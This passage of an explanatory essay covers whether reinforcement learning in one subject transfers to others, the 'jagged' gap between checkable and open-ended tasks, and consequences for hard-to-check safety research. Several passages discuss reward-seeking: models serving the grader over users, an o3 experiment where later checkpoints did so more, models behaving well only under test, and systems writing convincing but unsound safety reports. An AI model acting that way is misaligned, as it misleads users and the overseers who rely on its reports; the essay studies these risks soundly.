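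The same applies to tracing ropes and counting loops, where models did badly even though a program can generate the pictures and the right answers. Developers may not have cared enough about these tasks, as Karpathy could argue. But developers rarely publish what they train on, so outsiders can use "labs care" to explain almost any strength or weakness after the fact. To test his account, someone would need to know the training tasks in advance and predict the profile from them.

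### Whether practice in one subject helps others

Researchers can run that kind of test on small open models by choosing the practice tasks themselves. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave 5,000 prompts to each copy of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion weights that had only been pretrained. They varied the kind of prompt and the source of the reward. For mathematics and for questions on many subjects, a program compared the final answer with the known one. For chat prompts, which have no single right answer, a separate network trained on human preferences, called a reward model, scored the whole response.

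The table shows percentages on four tests. For the conversation test, the percentage is how often another language model prefers the trained model's answers to a reference model's, adjusted for answer length.

| Practice | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) | Conversation (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 43.4 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 43.4 | 29.9 |
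| Many subjects, checked answers | 77.6 | 84.2 | 38.9 | 35.1 |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 49.0 | 54.0 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 49.0 | 61.2 |

Practising mathematics raised the programming score by 24 points, although the prompts contained almost no programming. Practising chat raised it by nearly as much, and raised the mathematics score almost as much as practising mathematics did. The gains therefore don't seem to depend on anything specific to mathematics, so they aren't strong evidence that reasoning skills carry over. One plausible explanation is that several kinds of practice help a base model use abilities it already has.

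The mathematics gain came from better reasoning as well as better formatting. Yin and colleagues sorted the errors and found that mathematics practice had cut reasoning errors from 26.6 to 19.6 percent of problems, while correctly reasoned but badly formatted answers had fallen only from 1.8 to 0.6 percent.

The model's science score did not improve after training on mathematics, and it fell after training on many subjects, most of them scientific. The drop was only nine of the test's 198 questions, so it could be chance. The score also moved by about seven points when the researchers changed reward models, which suggests that small changes on this test mean little.

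The differences in conversation scores are far too large to be due to chance. Practice with checked answers improved conversation, but from a very low base, since nobody had trained the original model to chat. The improvement was also much smaller than the one from training with the reward model. More practice with checked answers didn't help either. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers had trained on 46 times as many prompts of this kind, scored 30.3.

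Both the prompts and the reward mattered. Replacing the checking program with the reward model raised the conversation score by 12.7 points with prompts from many subjects, but by only 4.4 points with mathematics prompts, where there is little to judge beyond the answer.

Other studies have found both gains and losses:

- *REASONING GYM* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on games. The model stayed poor at the games but improved by 21.8 percent on algebra tasks and 13.1 percent on a group of tasks labelled cognition.
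- In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), which used Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion weights, practice in mathematics improved puzzle-solving but often made programming worse. Practice in programming helped an instruction-tuned model with most other tasks. It could harm the base model, which picked up the rigid format of code and then gave answers that the scoring program could not read.
- *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples to mathematical statements. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 13 to 55 percent after it imitated worked examples, and to 65 percent after reinforcement learning. The first jump was partly a matter of format, because the original model rarely gave its answers in the required form. The last 10 points are better evidence of transfer, although only from one kind of mathematics to another.

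Mathematics practice helped programming in one study and often hurt it in another. The gradient rule allows either result, because the effect depends on the model's weights at the start of practice and on what the practice rewards. The studies also used different models and scored answers differently. Results from small models may also not hold for the largest ones, because developers of leading models already train them on many subjects at once.

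Imitation seems to transfer less well than reinforcement learning. When Yin and colleagues trained their model to imitate 5,000 mathematics solutions, its mathematics score fell to 65.8 percent and its science score to 10.1 percent. Guessing would score about 25 percent on the science test, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) cites work by Huan and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on mathematics improved a wide range of other abilities, while imitating mathematics solutions improved them only to a limited extent.

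### Varied practice and general strategies

Practice on many subjects might favour habits that are useful in all of them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations, presents a mathematical framework for why some of a model's traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, each of which is a type of task together with its reward.

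A simplified example shows why training in many environments favors general strategies. Suppose a trick that works in only one environment starts with odds of 1 to 100, and a general strategy starts with odds of 1 to 10,000. Each round of training doubles the odds of whatever earned a reward. After 20 rounds in a single environment, both odds have doubled 20 times, so the trick's odds are still 100 times higher. If each of the 20 rounds uses a different environment with its own trick, each trick's odds double only once, reaching 1 to 50, while the general strategy's odds double every time and reach about 105 to 1.

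Broad training may make a model's abilities more even. A model that learns to check its work in 20 kinds of task may also check it in the twenty-first. But broad training can also reinforce bad strategies that earn rewards in many environments, such as working out what the grader rewards and providing that instead of what the user needs. *Physics of RL*, which uses a simpler model of the same idea, finds that a greater variety of environments can make such reward-seeking dominant even when it starts out very rare.

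Evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning and used invented documents to teach each one that its grader preferred one thing and its users another. Versions from later in training followed the grader's preference more. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Neither experiment tests the prediction about variety. Testing it would require training copies of one model on different numbers of environments with the same total computation.

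### A growing chasm or closing valleys

Researchers disagree about whether AI's performance on tasks without a simple check will catch up. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but on their view, scores in mathematics and programming should keep pulling ahead of performance on work such as setting a research agenda or advising a company.

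The limits of reinforcement learning are one possible cause of uneven competence. In *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026), the economist Joshua Gans warns that coding is not representative of what AI does, because feedback is so much easier to get in coding. According to the article, reinforcement learning works less well in creative writing, philosophy and even some sciences, where good and bad are harder to define.

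Others expect the gap to close. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, told Metz that "the valleys in the technology are closing" as companies find weaknesses and fix them. Karpathy thinks people can make almost everything verifiable to some extent, and he suggests using a council of language models to judge writing. If he is right, models should improve quickly at open-ended work once developers have good enough graders.

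Another hope is that training a model on more kinds of tasks will improve its open-ended abilities, even without perfect graders and even on tasks it wasn't directly trained on. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* trains a model on checkable and uncheckable tasks together, and points out that DeepSeek-R1 became very good at creative writing although most of its reinforcement learning was on reasoning. That example is weak evidence of transfer, because DeepSeek also trained R1 on examples of writing.

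The results of Yin and colleagues partly support both sides. Training with rewards only for checked answers left conversation far behind, even with 46 times as many prompts. This fits the view that the gap would grow if developers relied only on such rewards. Training with a reward model then closed much of the gap without clearly harming mathematics. But the test of conversation also relied on a language model's judgement, and a model trained to score well with one automated judge might score well with another without being more useful to people. On a second test, the advantage of chat training remained after an adjustment for length and formatting, so longer or neater answers don't fully explain it.

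Conversation is also one of the easier open-ended tasks to grade, because a reader can tell within a minute whether a reply is helpful. Nobody can judge a research agenda that quickly. A reward model for research agendas would have to learn from expert opinions, and experts disagree and are often wrong. So the longer the quality of work takes to become clear, the less graders will probably help.

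The steep rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index shows that models can improve rapidly at work that people have to judge. It doesn't settle the dispute, because the gap between checkable and open-ended work can widen even as models improve at both. A better test would compare the two kinds of task within one subject, using the same models over several years. In mathematics, for instance, researchers could track how well models prove a given conjecture and how well they choose conjectures worth proving. Kapoor and his co-authors should expect the gap between these abilities to widen, while Karpathy's view implies that models' skill at choosing conjectures will catch up as graders improve.

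### Safety research that is hard to check

The outcome matters for AI safety research, much of which is hard to check. If AI systems take over a growing share of research, they will probably speed up the parts they do best. Developers can quickly test a change to a training method by running it on a small model and seeing whether the loss falls or a test score rises. They have no comparable test for whether a safety argument leaves out a danger.

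Some safety questions are easy to check, and some capabilities research, such as choosing a long-term direction, is hard to check. Researchers can easily test whether a monitor catches attacks they have planted, or whether a model can relearn hazardous biology after an unlearning method has suppressed it. AI systems could practise answering both questions with automatic rewards. Other safety questions are much harder to check, such as whether a monitor would catch an attack that nobody has thought of, whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, or whether a method that works today will work on a more capable model.

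Some questions about reward-seeking are easier to answer than others. vigji could repeat the experiment fairly easily, during a training course, because Olmo 3's developers had published versions from before and after RLVR. It is harder to explain why Olmo 3 differs from o3, or to predict which of them future models will resemble. Apollo Research hopes to make such questions easier to test by replacing qualitative arguments about training with measurements. If it succeeds, more safety research will have the quick feedback that has helped mathematics and programming.

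Using imperfect graders for the rest is risky. If a developer rewards an AI system for safety reports that reviewers find convincing, the system may learn to find real problems, or it may learn to write convincing reports. The reward is the same whenever reviewers cannot tell the difference. Overrating a weak poem does little harm, but an overrated safety report might lead a developer to release a dangerous model.
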